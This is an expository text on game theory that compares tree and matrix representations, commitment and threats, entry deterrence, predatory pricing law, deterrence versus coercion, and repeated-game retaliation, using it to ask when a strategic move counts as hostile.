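Now suppose the incumbent's board has to send sealed instructions to a local manager before it knows whether the entrant has entered, and cannot change them afterwards. The payoff matrix is the same as before, but the only subgame in this tree is the whole game, because the board chooses without knowing the entrant's move. Both equilibria are now subgame perfect.

Selten and others concluded that turning a tree into a matrix loses information. They held that the two entry games are different and that a theory that cannot distinguish them is incomplete. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) give a precise sense in which the games differ in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*. They ignore payoffs and count two trees as equivalent if the players' merged strategies lead to the same paths in both. The original entry game has three paths (stay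 out, enter and accommodate, enter and fight). The game with sealed instructions has four, because the board may have written either instruction when the entrant stays out.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that trees equivalent in this sense can be transformed into each other by only interchanging and coalescing moves, in either direction. Turning the original entry game into the sealed-instructions version requires adding a superfluous move. The modeller gives the incumbent a choice after the entrant stays out that affects nobody's payoff, and puts it in the same information set as the real choice after entry. The incumbent then no longer knows whether the entrant has entered. Anyone who thinks this knowledge matters should reject the transformation.

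But subgame perfection has a similar problem, even with a transformation that Battigalli and colleagues accept. In another game from Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 can take a guaranteed payoff of 5 or go on to a second stage. There, Player 1 chooses U or D, and Player 2 chooses L, C or R without seeing Player 1's choice.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the safe payoff** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
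| **Go on, then U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **Go on, then D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

Every equilibrium of the second stage gives Player 1 at least 6, so in any subgame-perfect equilibrium Player 1 goes on. But Player 1 learns nothing between deciding to go on and choosing U or D, so a modeller can coalesce the two decisions into a single choice from three options. The second stage then stops being a subgame, because it would have to start in the middle of Player 2's information set. That lets in an equilibrium in which Player 1 takes the safe 5 because Player 2 would toss a coin between L and C. (Against the coin, U gives Player 1 only 4 and D gives 3.5.)

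The set of subgame-perfect equilibria has changed, even though no player has gained or lost any option or information. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger say that all known equilibrium refinements defined on the tree are fragile in this way. This criticism seems fair. The entry game shows that backward reasoning matters, but not that subgame perfection is the right way to express it.

### Backward reasoning without the tree

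For the entry game, the matrix is enough to rule out the empty threat. Planning to accommodate weakly dominates planning to fight, since it gives the incumbent the same payoff if the entrant stays out and a higher payoff if the entrant comes in. A rule that players never use weakly dominated strategies (admissibility) removes the threat without specifying who moves first. It also removes the threat from the sealed instructions, because a board that isn't quite sure the entrant will stay out has no reason to write "fight".

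Admissibility doesn't help with the safe 5, because no strategy in that matrix dominates another. Applying the rule repeatedly can also give contradictory answers. Hillas and Kohlberg show this with a game in which Player 1 chooses T, M or B and Player 2 chooses L or R. T gives Player 1 2 against L and 1 against R, while M and B always give 0. Player 2 gets 1 if the players choose M and L or B and R, and 0 otherwise.

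T dominates both M and B. If one deletes B first, L dominates R and the outcome is (2, 0). If one deletes M first, R dominates L and the outcome is (1, 0).

A more powerful tool is proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. It assumes that players might choose any strategy by mistake, but that mistakes are much rarer when they lower the player's payoff more. A proper equilibrium is one that survives as the mistakes become vanishingly unlikely. In the game with the safe 5, suppose again that Player 2 would toss a coin between L and C. If Player 1 goes on by mistake, it is almost certainly to U, because U gives Player 1 an average of 4 and D gives only 3.5. Player 2's best reply to U is L, so Player 2 wouldn't toss the coin. And if Player 2 chooses L, Player 1 can get 8 by going on to U, so taking the safe 5 no longer makes sense.

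This argument uses only the matrix, but it reaches the same answer as backward reasoning in the tree. Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a matrix corresponds to a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree that has that matrix. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan for the rest of the game is optimal at every information set, allowing for small mistakes by the others, so the equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

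The matrix can even exclude outcomes that subgame perfection allows. In a game that Kohlberg and Mertens used, Player 1 can either stop, which gives Player 1 2 and Player 2 5, or go on to a stage where the players must coordinate. There, Player 1 chooses U or D and Player 2 chooses L or R. The payoffs are (4, 1) for U and L, (1, 4) for D and R, and (0, 0) otherwise. Stopping is subgame perfect if Player 1 believes that going on would lead to D and R. But going on and choosing D gives Player 1 at most 1, so stopping strictly dominates it. Once that strategy is eliminated, Player 2 has no reason to choose R, and Player 1 can go on and get 4. In the tree, Player 2 sees that Player 1 has turned down a certain 2 and infers that Player 1 is aiming for 4. Game theorists call this forward induction. Anyone judging hostility also has to treat past moves as evidence of what a player is trying to do.

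Govindan and Wilson combine the two views. They assume, roughly, that adding redundant strategies to a game should not affect its solution, and that a solution must pass a strict test of backward reasoning in every tree. They prove that any solution concept meeting both requirements selects sets of equilibria that each include a stable set, as Kohlberg and Mertens define it. A stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that, after any sufficiently small perturbation of players' strategies, the game still has an equilibrium close to the set. The solution is therefore a set instead of a single equilibrium, though Kohlberg and Mertens regard this as a minor departure because each set contains only one equilibrium in all but exceptional games.

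Backward reasoning is also open to challenge. Suppose Player 1 can end a game with 3 for each player, and can get at most 2 by letting it continue. If Player 1 lets it continue anyway, Player 2 has seen an irrational move and may have no reason to expect rational ones from then on. This objection is weaker in the entry game, because entering is rational if the incumbent will accommodate. But Hillas and Kohlberg report a result by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine that does apply there. If players can take an unexpected move as a sign that the modeller misdescribed the game, including the other players' payoffs, then every Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing. An entrant who suspects that the incumbent would enjoy a price war has a good reason to stay out, so a reputation for fighting is valuable to the incumbent.

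### Enough for equilibrium, but not for judging an act

The replies make a strong case that a matrix of strategies contains what one needs to find self-enforcing equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg limit their claim to these equilibria and say explicitly that other kinds of solution, or the strategies people actually play, need not satisfy the same invariances.

Whether an act is hostile can depend on details that the payoff matrix omits. An incumbent that sees a new firm enter and then starts a price war knowingly gives up 2 units of payoff to make the entrant 2 units worse off. A board that posted an instruction to start a price war if a firm entered, confident that none would, took a risk with a rival's business but didn't choose to attack a firm it knew was there. The two cases have the same strategies and payoffs, and therefore the same matrix, but many people would judge them differently.

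The reduced normal form can also make it harder to work out what happened. In Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's three-move game, the merged table has three strategies for Player 1, two for Player 2 and four possible paths. They show that no tree has this as its unreduced table. In such a tree, each player could have only one decision point, since two would give at least four strategies. If Player 1 moved first, two of Player 1's choices would have to end the game immediately, but in the table only one does. If Player 2 moved first, one of Player 2's choices would have to end the game, and neither does. Reconstructing the original game therefore requires knowing which strategies were merged.

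### The size of the table

Even a modeller who accepts the matrix in principle may find it too large to write down. Merging equivalent strategies shrinks it considerably. In the twice-played prisoner's dilemma, each player has 32 strategies, but some differ only at decision points that the player's own first move rules out. A player who defects in the first round, for example, never reaches the two decision points that follow their own cooperation. After merging, a strategy consists of a first move and a response to each of the other player's two possible first moves, which gives 2³ = 8 strategies. Over three rounds, merging reduces the number from 2,097,152 to 2⁷ = 128.

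| Rounds | Decision points per player | Strategies | Strategies after merging | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 128 | 43 |
| 4 | 85 | about 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 32,768 | 171 |

The merged table still grows very fast. With five rounds it has more than two billion rows.

The last column of the table counts the units of the sequence form, a representation that avoids this growth. It assigns a weight to each sequence of a player's own actions, together with what the player has observed along the way, rather than a probability to each complete plan. The empty sequence, before the player has done anything, has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. For example, if a player cooperates in the first round with probability 0.8, and after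 mutual cooperation cooperates again with probability 0.5, the sequence "cooperate, see cooperation, cooperate" has weight 0.4, and so does the version that ends in defection. The probability of reaching a leaf of the tree is the product of the two players' weights for it and the probability of any chance moves on the way. A player's expected payoff is found by multiplying each leaf's probability by the player's payoff there and adding the results. Each action at each information set adds one sequence, so the number of sequences grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The twice-played dilemma needs 11 weights per player and payoffs for 16 leaves, compared with 1,024 cells in the full matrix. The method requires players to remember their own past moves and observations, because otherwise more than one of a player's sequences might lead to the same information set. For two-player zero-sum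 games, it turns the search for an equilibrium into a linear programme, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently.

### Plans and single actions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument applies only to tables whose rows and columns are complete plans. This is easy to forget in the entry game, because each firm has just one decision point and the table of plans is no bigger than a table of actions. In the cell where the entrant stays out and the incumbent chooses "fight," the incumbent only plans to fight if the entrant comes in, so no price war takes place and the incumbent gets 2. Someone who read "fight" as an action would take the same cell to describe a price war against a firm that isn't in the market, and would include that war in a list of hostile acts even though it never happened.

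Selten and his opponents disagree about whether a table that includes conditional strategies, such as copying the other player's move, preserves everything that matters about the game tree. The two-by-two table of the prisoner's dilemma has no such strategies, so even if his opponents are right, that would not justify using it for a game in which one player can respond to the other.

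## Order of moves: threats, commitments and exclusion

When Hernán Cortez landed in Mexico with a small force, he burned his ships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story as an early example of strategic reasoning. His soldiers could no longer retreat, so they had to fight. The Aztecs saw the fire, decided to avoid a commander this sure of himself, and withdrew. The fire did them no damage, but it worked because it came first and they could see it. If both sides had chosen at once, Cortez would only have lost his ships.

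Letting one player move first, in full view of the other, is enough to change which moves look hostile, even if everything else about the one-shot model stays the same. The players still meet only once, and both know all the payoffs.

### Commitments, threats and promises

The standard account of such moves comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. In his example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying he will go no higher doesn't work, because the seller knows he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller must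 accept $16,000 or keep the house.

The buyer has changed only his own payoffs, and only for the worse, but the seller still loses up to $4,000. The trick can fail if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet. If the seller has already made a similar bet against selling for less than $19,000, there is no sale.

Schelling (1980) distinguishes several moves of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. An ordinary commitment fixes what a player will do, which amounts to moving first. A threat commits a player to a response that the player would rather not make once the other has moved. If the player would want to respond that way anyway, Schelling calls the announcement a warning, since it only conveys true information. A promise also commits a player to a response, usually one that the other player welcomes. Schelling had trouble defining promises exactly, and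 concluded that threats and promises are best treated as two aspects of one tactic.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, if Player 2, who moves second, makes a binding commitment to copy Player 1's move, Player 1 cooperates and both players get 3 instead of the usual 1. This commitment combines a warning to defect if Player 1 defects with a promise to cooperate if Player 1 cooperates. Only the promise needs a commitment, because Player 2 would defect against a defector anyway but must give up a payoff of 5 to cooperate with a cooperator. Anyone who hears only the warning will mistake a generous offer for a hostile one.

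### The advantage of moving first

Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed the value of the first move in 1934, in a model of two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16 (the Cournot equilibrium). If one firm produces first and the other sees how much, the leader produces 6. The follower's best reply is 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

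The leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7, yet the leader's move is not a formal defection from the simultaneous equilibrium. The definition of defection holds the other player's strategy fixed, and if the follower kept producing 4, an output of 6 would earn the leader only 12 instead of 16. The leader gains only because the follower cuts its output. Customers also gain, because they get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 units at a price of 4, so a modeller who counts them may not see the leader's move as harmful.

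Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a smaller game of the same kind. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives its payoffs, with the leader's payoff first in each pair. The labels here follow the production story.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
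| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

When the firms choose simultaneously, moderate output is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and each firm gets a payoff of 4. If the leader moves first, it can produce a lot, and the follower cuts back. The leader then gets 5 and the follower gets 2.

A leader who can commit to a probability does better still. Suppose the leader publicly commits to produce a lot slightly more than half the time, and the follower must choose before learning the outcome of the draw. Producing little is then slightly better for the follower, and the leader gets about 5.5. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit in this way never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

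Security agencies use this model to plan patrols. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes ARMOR, which has randomised the checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, and PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard uses to schedule patrols in several ports. The defender is the leader in these games, so the player who exploits the first move may well be the one trying to prevent harm. The usual justification for treating the defender as the leader is that an attacker can watch the patrols many times and learn how often each place has a guard before choosing a target (Conitzer, 2016, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*).

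### An investment that keeps a rival out

In the entry game, the incumbent's threat of a price war fails because fighting gives it −1 and accommodating gives it 1. Now let it make an investment before the entrant decides. The investment costs 0.5 and raises the incumbent's payoff from fighting from −1 to 1.5 before that cost. It could be equipment that makes large volumes cheap to produce. With the entrant's payoff first, the outcomes are:

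| | Without the investment | With the investment |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates** | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent fights** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The entrant's payoffs are the same in both columns. If the entrant's decision stays fixed, the investment can't benefit the incumbent. The incumbent loses 0.5 if the entrant stays out, or if the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. Investing and then fighting gives the incumbent 1, no more than it would get by accommodating without the investment. Under the one-shot tests, the investment is therefore a waste of money that harms nobody.

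In the tree, the incumbent has already spent the 0.5 when the entrant arrives. The incumbent would then get 1 from fighting and 0.5 from accommodating, so it would fight, and the entrant stays out. The investment doesn't change the entrant's payoff from any outcome, but by deterring entry it lowers the payoff the entrant ends up with from 1 to 0 and raises the incumbent's from 1 to 1.5.

The plan works only if the cost is below 1, because otherwise the incumbent would do at least as well by sharing the market. The incumbent must also be unable to recover the cost. If it could sell the equipment for 0.5 after entry, accommodating would give it 1, the same as fighting, so the entrant could no longer be sure of a price war.

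Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole developed a general way to classify such investments in a 1984 paper, *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. Write K for the size of the investment, x for what the incumbent does after entry, and π for the entrant's profit. The effect of a little more investment on the entrant is

dπ/dK = ∂π/∂K + (∂π/∂x)(dx/dK).

The first term is the direct effect, with the incumbent's later behaviour held fixed. The second is the strategic effect, which works by changing that behaviour. The entrant's own adjustment drops out because its choice was already optimal. In the entry game the direct effect is zero, so the whole effect is strategic.

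An investment makes the incumbent "tough" if its total effect lowers the entrant's profit and "soft" if it raises it. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent should invest heavily in whatever makes it tough. But if keeping the entrant out costs too much, the incumbent must consider how the entrant will compete. Firms that choose quantities tend to cut back when a rival expands, while firms that choose prices tend to follow a rival's price up or down.

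| Incumbent's aim | Investment makes it tough | Investment makes it soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the entrant out** | Invest heavily ("top dog") | Hold back ("lean and hungry") |
| **Live with the entrant, competing on quantity** | Invest heavily ("top dog") | Hold back ("lean and hungry") |
| **Live with the entrant, competing on price** | Hold back ("puppy dog") | Invest heavily ("fat cat") |

Advertising, for example, can make an incumbent less willing to compete on price. A firm with many loyal customers doesn't want to cut its price to all of them just to fight over the rest, which leaves room for a newcomer. An incumbent that wants to keep others out may therefore advertise less than it otherwise would, so holding back can also be a form of exclusion.

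Avinash Dixit's 1980 model of factory capacity shows how ordinary an investment can look even when it keeps a rival out. The price is again 12 minus total output. Each unit of capacity costs 3, using it is free, and the newcomer must also pay 5 to enter the market. If neither firm has built anything in advance, each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 9. After paying the entry cost, the newcomer keeps 4, so it enters.

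Suppose the incumbent has already built capacity for 5 units. Those units cost nothing more to make, so it would produce all 5 even against a rival. The entrant's best reply would be 2 units, at a price of 5. It would earn 4 before the entry cost and lose 1 after it, so it stays out. The incumbent then sells 5 units at a price of 7 and makes 20, compared with 9 if it had shared the market.

An investigator would find no idle machines. In an earlier model by Michael Spence, incumbents held spare capacity to deter entry, but Dixit found that an incumbent in his own model would use all the capacity it built. The factory isn't suspiciously large either, since a monopolist with no potential rivals would build capacity for 4.5 units and charge 7.50. The threat of entry has lowered the price a little, but not to the 6 that buyers would have paid if the entrant had come in.

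### Predatory pricing

Courts face the same problem when a large firm cuts its prices and a smaller rival complains. Every price cut that wins customers hurts a competitor, and competition law exists partly to encourage such cuts. A cut is predatory, roughly, if the firm makes it to drive the rival out and charge more afterwards.

Suppose a price war costs the incumbent 4 this period compared with normal pricing. Next period, the incumbent earns 10 if the rival has left and 3 if it hasn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving the rival out is worth 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3 today, so a successful price war brings a net gain of 2.3. A one-shot model includes only the loss of 4, so the price war looks like a mistake. If the chance that the price war drives the rival out is below about 63 per cent (4/6.3), the incumbent should price normally.

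Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed a definition on these lines in 1981. In their account, a firm preys on a rival if it responds to that rival by giving up profit it could have earned with the rival still in business, in order to drive the rival out and then collect extra monopoly profit. They also require conditions that could let the plan work, such as obstacles that keep other firms from entering once prices rise. A price cut that raises the firm's profit immediately isn't predation, even if it ruins a less efficient competitor.

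This definition compares the firm's profit with what its best alternative would have earned, so a firm can meet it without selling at a loss. If normal pricing would have earned the incumbent 6 in the first period and the price war cuts that to 2, the incumbent may still be charging more than its costs. Ordover and Willig would count the sacrifice of 4 as predation if it made sense only because the rival would leave.

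The US Supreme Court adopted a narrower rule in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes below cost to punish Liggett for its low prices and push it into raising them. The Court required a plaintiff in such a case to prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recouping the loss through higher prices later. The justices accepted that the jury had evidence of below-cost prices, but ruled against Liggett on recoupment. Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the cigarette market, so it couldn't have raised prices profitably unless the other large manufacturers did the same.

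The Court's reasoning depends on counting harm to buyers rather than harm to rivals. If a firm sells below cost and never recovers the money, its rival suffers, but buyers have had cheap cigarettes. With the two-period numbers, a price war that fails to earn the extra 7 would be lawful however much it cost the rival. The rule is also practical, because low prices are easy to mistake for predation, and a court that punishes them too readily will discourage real competition.

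The main criticism of the recoupment test is that it can miss returns earned outside the market where the price war took place. Patrick Bolton, Joseph Brodley and Michael Riordan argued in 2000 that the courts were relying on an outdated view of predation as nearly always irrational. A firm may recover its losses in other markets, for instance by gaining a reputation that deters other entrants. A plaintiff with evidence from only the original market will then lose a sound case. The European Court of Justice, by contrast, held in *France Télécom* (2009) that a finding of predatory pricing did not require proof that the firm could recoup its losses.

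Both legal systems examine what happens after the price cut, which takes them beyond a one-shot model. They differ on how much of this a plaintiff has to prove. The Ordover and Willig definition seems closer than the American rule to what people usually mean by a hostile price cut, but it is harder to apply because a court has to estimate the profits the firm would have made at prices it never charged.

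### Deterrence and coercion

A deterrent threat can look hostile without hurting anyone, whereas an excluding investment looks harmless but hurts a rival. Suppose a neighbour can attack a defender or leave it alone, and both get 0 if there is no attack. If the neighbour attacks and the defender gives in, the neighbour gets 2 and the defender −3. If the defender retaliates, the neighbour gets −4 and the defender −5. Retaliation is the most destructive action in the game, so a list of hostile acts compiled from the payoffs would put it at the top.

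Once attacked, the defender gives in, because giving in yields −3 and retaliating yields −5. The neighbour foresees this and attacks. But if the defender can visibly commit itself to retaliate, the neighbour does not attack and both get 0. The defender avoids the loss of 3 by committing to a terrible act that it never has to carry out. Schelling noted the paradox that making a threat more certain to be carried out if it is defied makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out.

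Schelling also wrote that no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. This holds only if nobody makes mistakes, and in his later book he allowed for the chance that the other player ignores a threat. If the neighbour attacks anyway with probability m, the defender loses 5m on average with the commitment and a certain 3 without it, so the commitment is worth making if m is below 0.6. A larger threat requires a more reliable opponent. If the defender would lose 50 instead of 5 by retaliating, m would have to be below 0.06.

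A simultaneous model can easily leave out the decision to make a threat. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, begin with a one-shot deterrence game in which one side chooses whether to follow through on a threat or bluff, and the other chooses whether to attack. They point out that making the threat is not a decision in this model. The game has two pure equilibria, one with an attack and one without. When they let the attacker see whether the deterrer has committed itself, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the deterrer commits and the attacker does not attack.

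That a threat is never carried out doesn't make it harmless, however. An extortionist tells a shopkeeper to pay 2 or lose the shop. If she believes him she pays, and he never lights a match. A natural way to separate this from deterrence is to ask what the target would have had without the threat. The table makes that comparison and adds what the target would have had if the person making the threat had not been there at all. (The last entry assumes that the entrant, alone in the market, would earn the incumbent's monopoly payoff of 2.)

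| Threat | Target's payoff without the threat | Target's payoff if it believes the threat | Target's payoff if the other player were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retaliate against an attack** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Burn the shop unless the owner pays** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Start a price war against an entrant** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three targets lose by the first comparison, so that comparison alone cannot separate deterrence from coercion. The last column compares each target's result with what it would have had if the other player had never existed. The neighbour is no worse off by this measure, because it could have gained the 2 it lost only by taking it from the defender. The shopkeeper and the entrant are both worse off.

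Schelling found a good example of pure coercion in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner he means to execute and has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo threatens to torture her brother unless she sleeps with him. Torture is useful to Angelo only as a threat, and only because she is there to hear it. She would have been better off if Angelo had never learned who she was.

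A threat combined with a promise can help or harm its target. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's commitment to copy the target's move raises the target's payoff from 1 to 3. In another of Schelling's games, the target gets 5 if there are no commitments. When the other player threatens to hold the target to 1 for making the usual choice and promises 4 for making a different one, the target takes the 4. Without the promise, which looks like a concession, the threat would have failed and the target would have kept the 5.

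The absence test also has a weakness, because the modeller has to imagine a world that isn't in the game tree. If two firms race to open up a new market, each would have had the whole market without the other, so the test counts each firm as harming the other just by entering. The test works best where one side clearly had something before the other arrived.

### When the first move is hard to see

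All these moves depend on the second player seeing what the first has done. Bagwell found that even slight noise in what the second player observes can eliminate the first mover's advantage.

In his game with the payoffs above, the follower might see only a report of the leader's output that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has produced a lot, it will treat any report of moderate output as an error and still produce little. But then the leader can switch to moderate output and get 6 instead of 5. So the leader can't produce a lot in an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In the only such equilibrium, both firms produce a moderate amount and each get 4, just as if they had moved simultaneously.

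van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomisation. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot with probability 0.99. The follower produces little when the report says "a lot". When it says "moderate", the leader's output is equally likely to have been moderate or misreported, and the follower produces little about 49 per cent of the time. The leader's average payoff is about 4.99, very close to the 5 it would get with a perfect report. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists in Bagwell's game as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time.

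The same is true of the entry game. Suppose the entrant has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about whether the incumbent has invested. If the entrant were certain of the investment, it would stay out whatever it saw, and the incumbent could save the 0.5 by not investing. But in a mixed equilibrium, the incumbent invests 99 per cent of the time, and the entrant stays out if it sees an investment and comes in about half the time if it doesn't. The incumbent gets about 1.5 on average and the entrant gets 0, so the exclusion is almost complete. In another equilibrium, the incumbent doesn't invest, and the entrant comes in and gets 1. Whether the incumbent can exclude the entrant therefore depends on which equilibrium the firms play.

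Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with students in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as Bagwell's, with payments in German marks. Each of the three main treatments had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds, each against a different opponent. The follower's information about the leader's choice was correct 100 per cent of the time in one treatment, 99 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third.

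| Noise | Leaders using the first-mover strategy, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **1 per cent** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| **10 per cent** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **10 per cent, ten rounds** | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10 per cent noise, the first round looked much as Bagwell had predicted, but the leaders soon learned to use their advantage. Followers mostly believed the report of the leader's move. They gave way in all but 16 of the 212 cases where it showed the first-mover strategy. The strange dip without noise seems to have come from boredom, since Huck and Müller thought some leaders in the simplest treatment switched just for a change.

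The results are strong evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. They support van Damme and Hurkens less firmly, because followers rarely saw a report of the other strategy, and we would need their behaviour in those cases to tell whether they were randomising carefully or simply trusting the report.

Later theory has reduced the problem but not removed it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games at least one subgame-perfect outcome survives small amounts of noise in observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* replaces the noise with a small cost of looking, and the first mover's advantage disappears again, because a follower who is sure what it will see has no reason to look. The advantage returns if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When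 the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that in contests it can also survive when the follower chooses how precisely to observe.

To judge an incumbent's motives, it helps to know whether the incumbent let others see its investment. A firm that announces a new factory long before it opens may be trying to scare off rivals, or may only be informing its shareholders. But if the firm keeps the factory secret from potential entrants, it can't have built the factory to deter them.

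## Repeated play: retaliation, reputation and extortion

A price war that pays off a year later makes sense only in a model with a second period. When players expect to meet again, each can respond to what the other did, and a player tempted to defect has to weigh the immediate gain against the effects on all later rounds.

### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round. Both plan to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever, a strategy known as the grim trigger. A player who sticks to the plan gets 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

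3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by stopping alone. The plan is therefore subgame perfect.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so cooperating is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. If δ is 0.6, permanent retaliation deters a defection that tit-for-tat would not.

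Retaliation can also hurt the retaliator. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat with δ at 0.8, and Player 2 has just defected while Player 1 cooperated. Player 2 will cooperate next, copying Player 1's last move. If Player 1 retaliates, the players take turns defecting, and Player 1 gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.64), or about 13.9. If Player 1 forgives the defection, both go back to cooperating and Player 1 gets 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Retaliating therefore lowers Player 1's payoff by about 1.1 and Player 2's by about 3.9. Tit-for-tat deters defection at this discount factor, but once a defection has happened, the player who is supposed to punish it would do better to forgive it.

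Retaliating leaves Player 1 worse off over the whole game, so it fails the condition of personal gain. In the table for a single round, however, it looks like a profitable attack and counts as a formal defection. Player 2 is cooperating again by the time Player 1 retaliates, so Player 1 gets 5 instead of 3 and Player 2 gets 0.

### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation can support arrangements that are much worse for one player than mutual cooperation. Suppose Player 2 always cooperates, while Player 1 defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. Player 1 averages 4 per round and Player 2 averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, neither player gains by departing when δ is above about 0.84. Player 2 accepts being exploited in half the rounds because the alternative is to get only 1 in every round after the departure.

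In this equilibrium, Player 1 normally exploits Player 2, and Player 2 would deviate by refusing to accept it. A modeller who uses the equilibrium as the baseline will find no formal defection in Player 1's behaviour.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed how general the problem is. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the dilemma it is 1. For any average payoffs that two players could reach by mixing the outcomes of the single round, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages, provided that each player gets more than their minimax payoff and both are patient enough.

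With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set of possible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, which makes it possible to reward one player without rewarding everyone equally. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players always receive the same payoff. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

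For two players, the proof uses a temporary punishment. After a deviation, each player holds the other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original pattern. If either fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again. The threat of a restart matters because punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff. In one of the paper's examples, the punisher gets −2 per round while the target gets 0. A player who joins an attack that lowers their own payoff may therefore be doing it only to avoid being the next target.

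The theorem shows how cooperation can survive among selfish players, but it also allows almost any other outcome. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) quotes a later remark by Fudenberg and Maskin that the theory has been "somewhat disappointing" because its predictions are not sharp. Since mutual cooperation, regular exploitation and permanent conflict can all be equilibria of the same game, anyone using the theorem to judge hostility has to take the baseline from outside it, such as from an agreement or an established practice.

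### Four ways to read one defection

Suppose we have records of four relationships, and in each one Player 1 defects (D) in round 4 while Player 2 cooperates (C).

| Possible reading | Player 1, rounds 3 to 7 | Player 2, rounds 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggression** | C D D D D | C C D D D |
| **Punishment** | C D C C C | D C C C C |
| **Error** | C D C C C | C C D C C |
| **Test** | C D C D D | C C C C C |

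In all four cases, round 4 gives Player 1 a payoff of 5 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. By then, only the punishment can be distinguished from the others, because it follows Player 2's defection in round 3. The other three records are identical until the later rounds, when the aggressor keeps defecting, the player who made a mistake accepts one round of retaliation, and the tester defects again after seeing that Player 2 doesn't retaliate.

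The history of play doesn't always show whether a defection was adversarial, though. A player who defects to see whether the other will retaliate, then backs off after retaliation, leaves the same record as one who defected by mistake.

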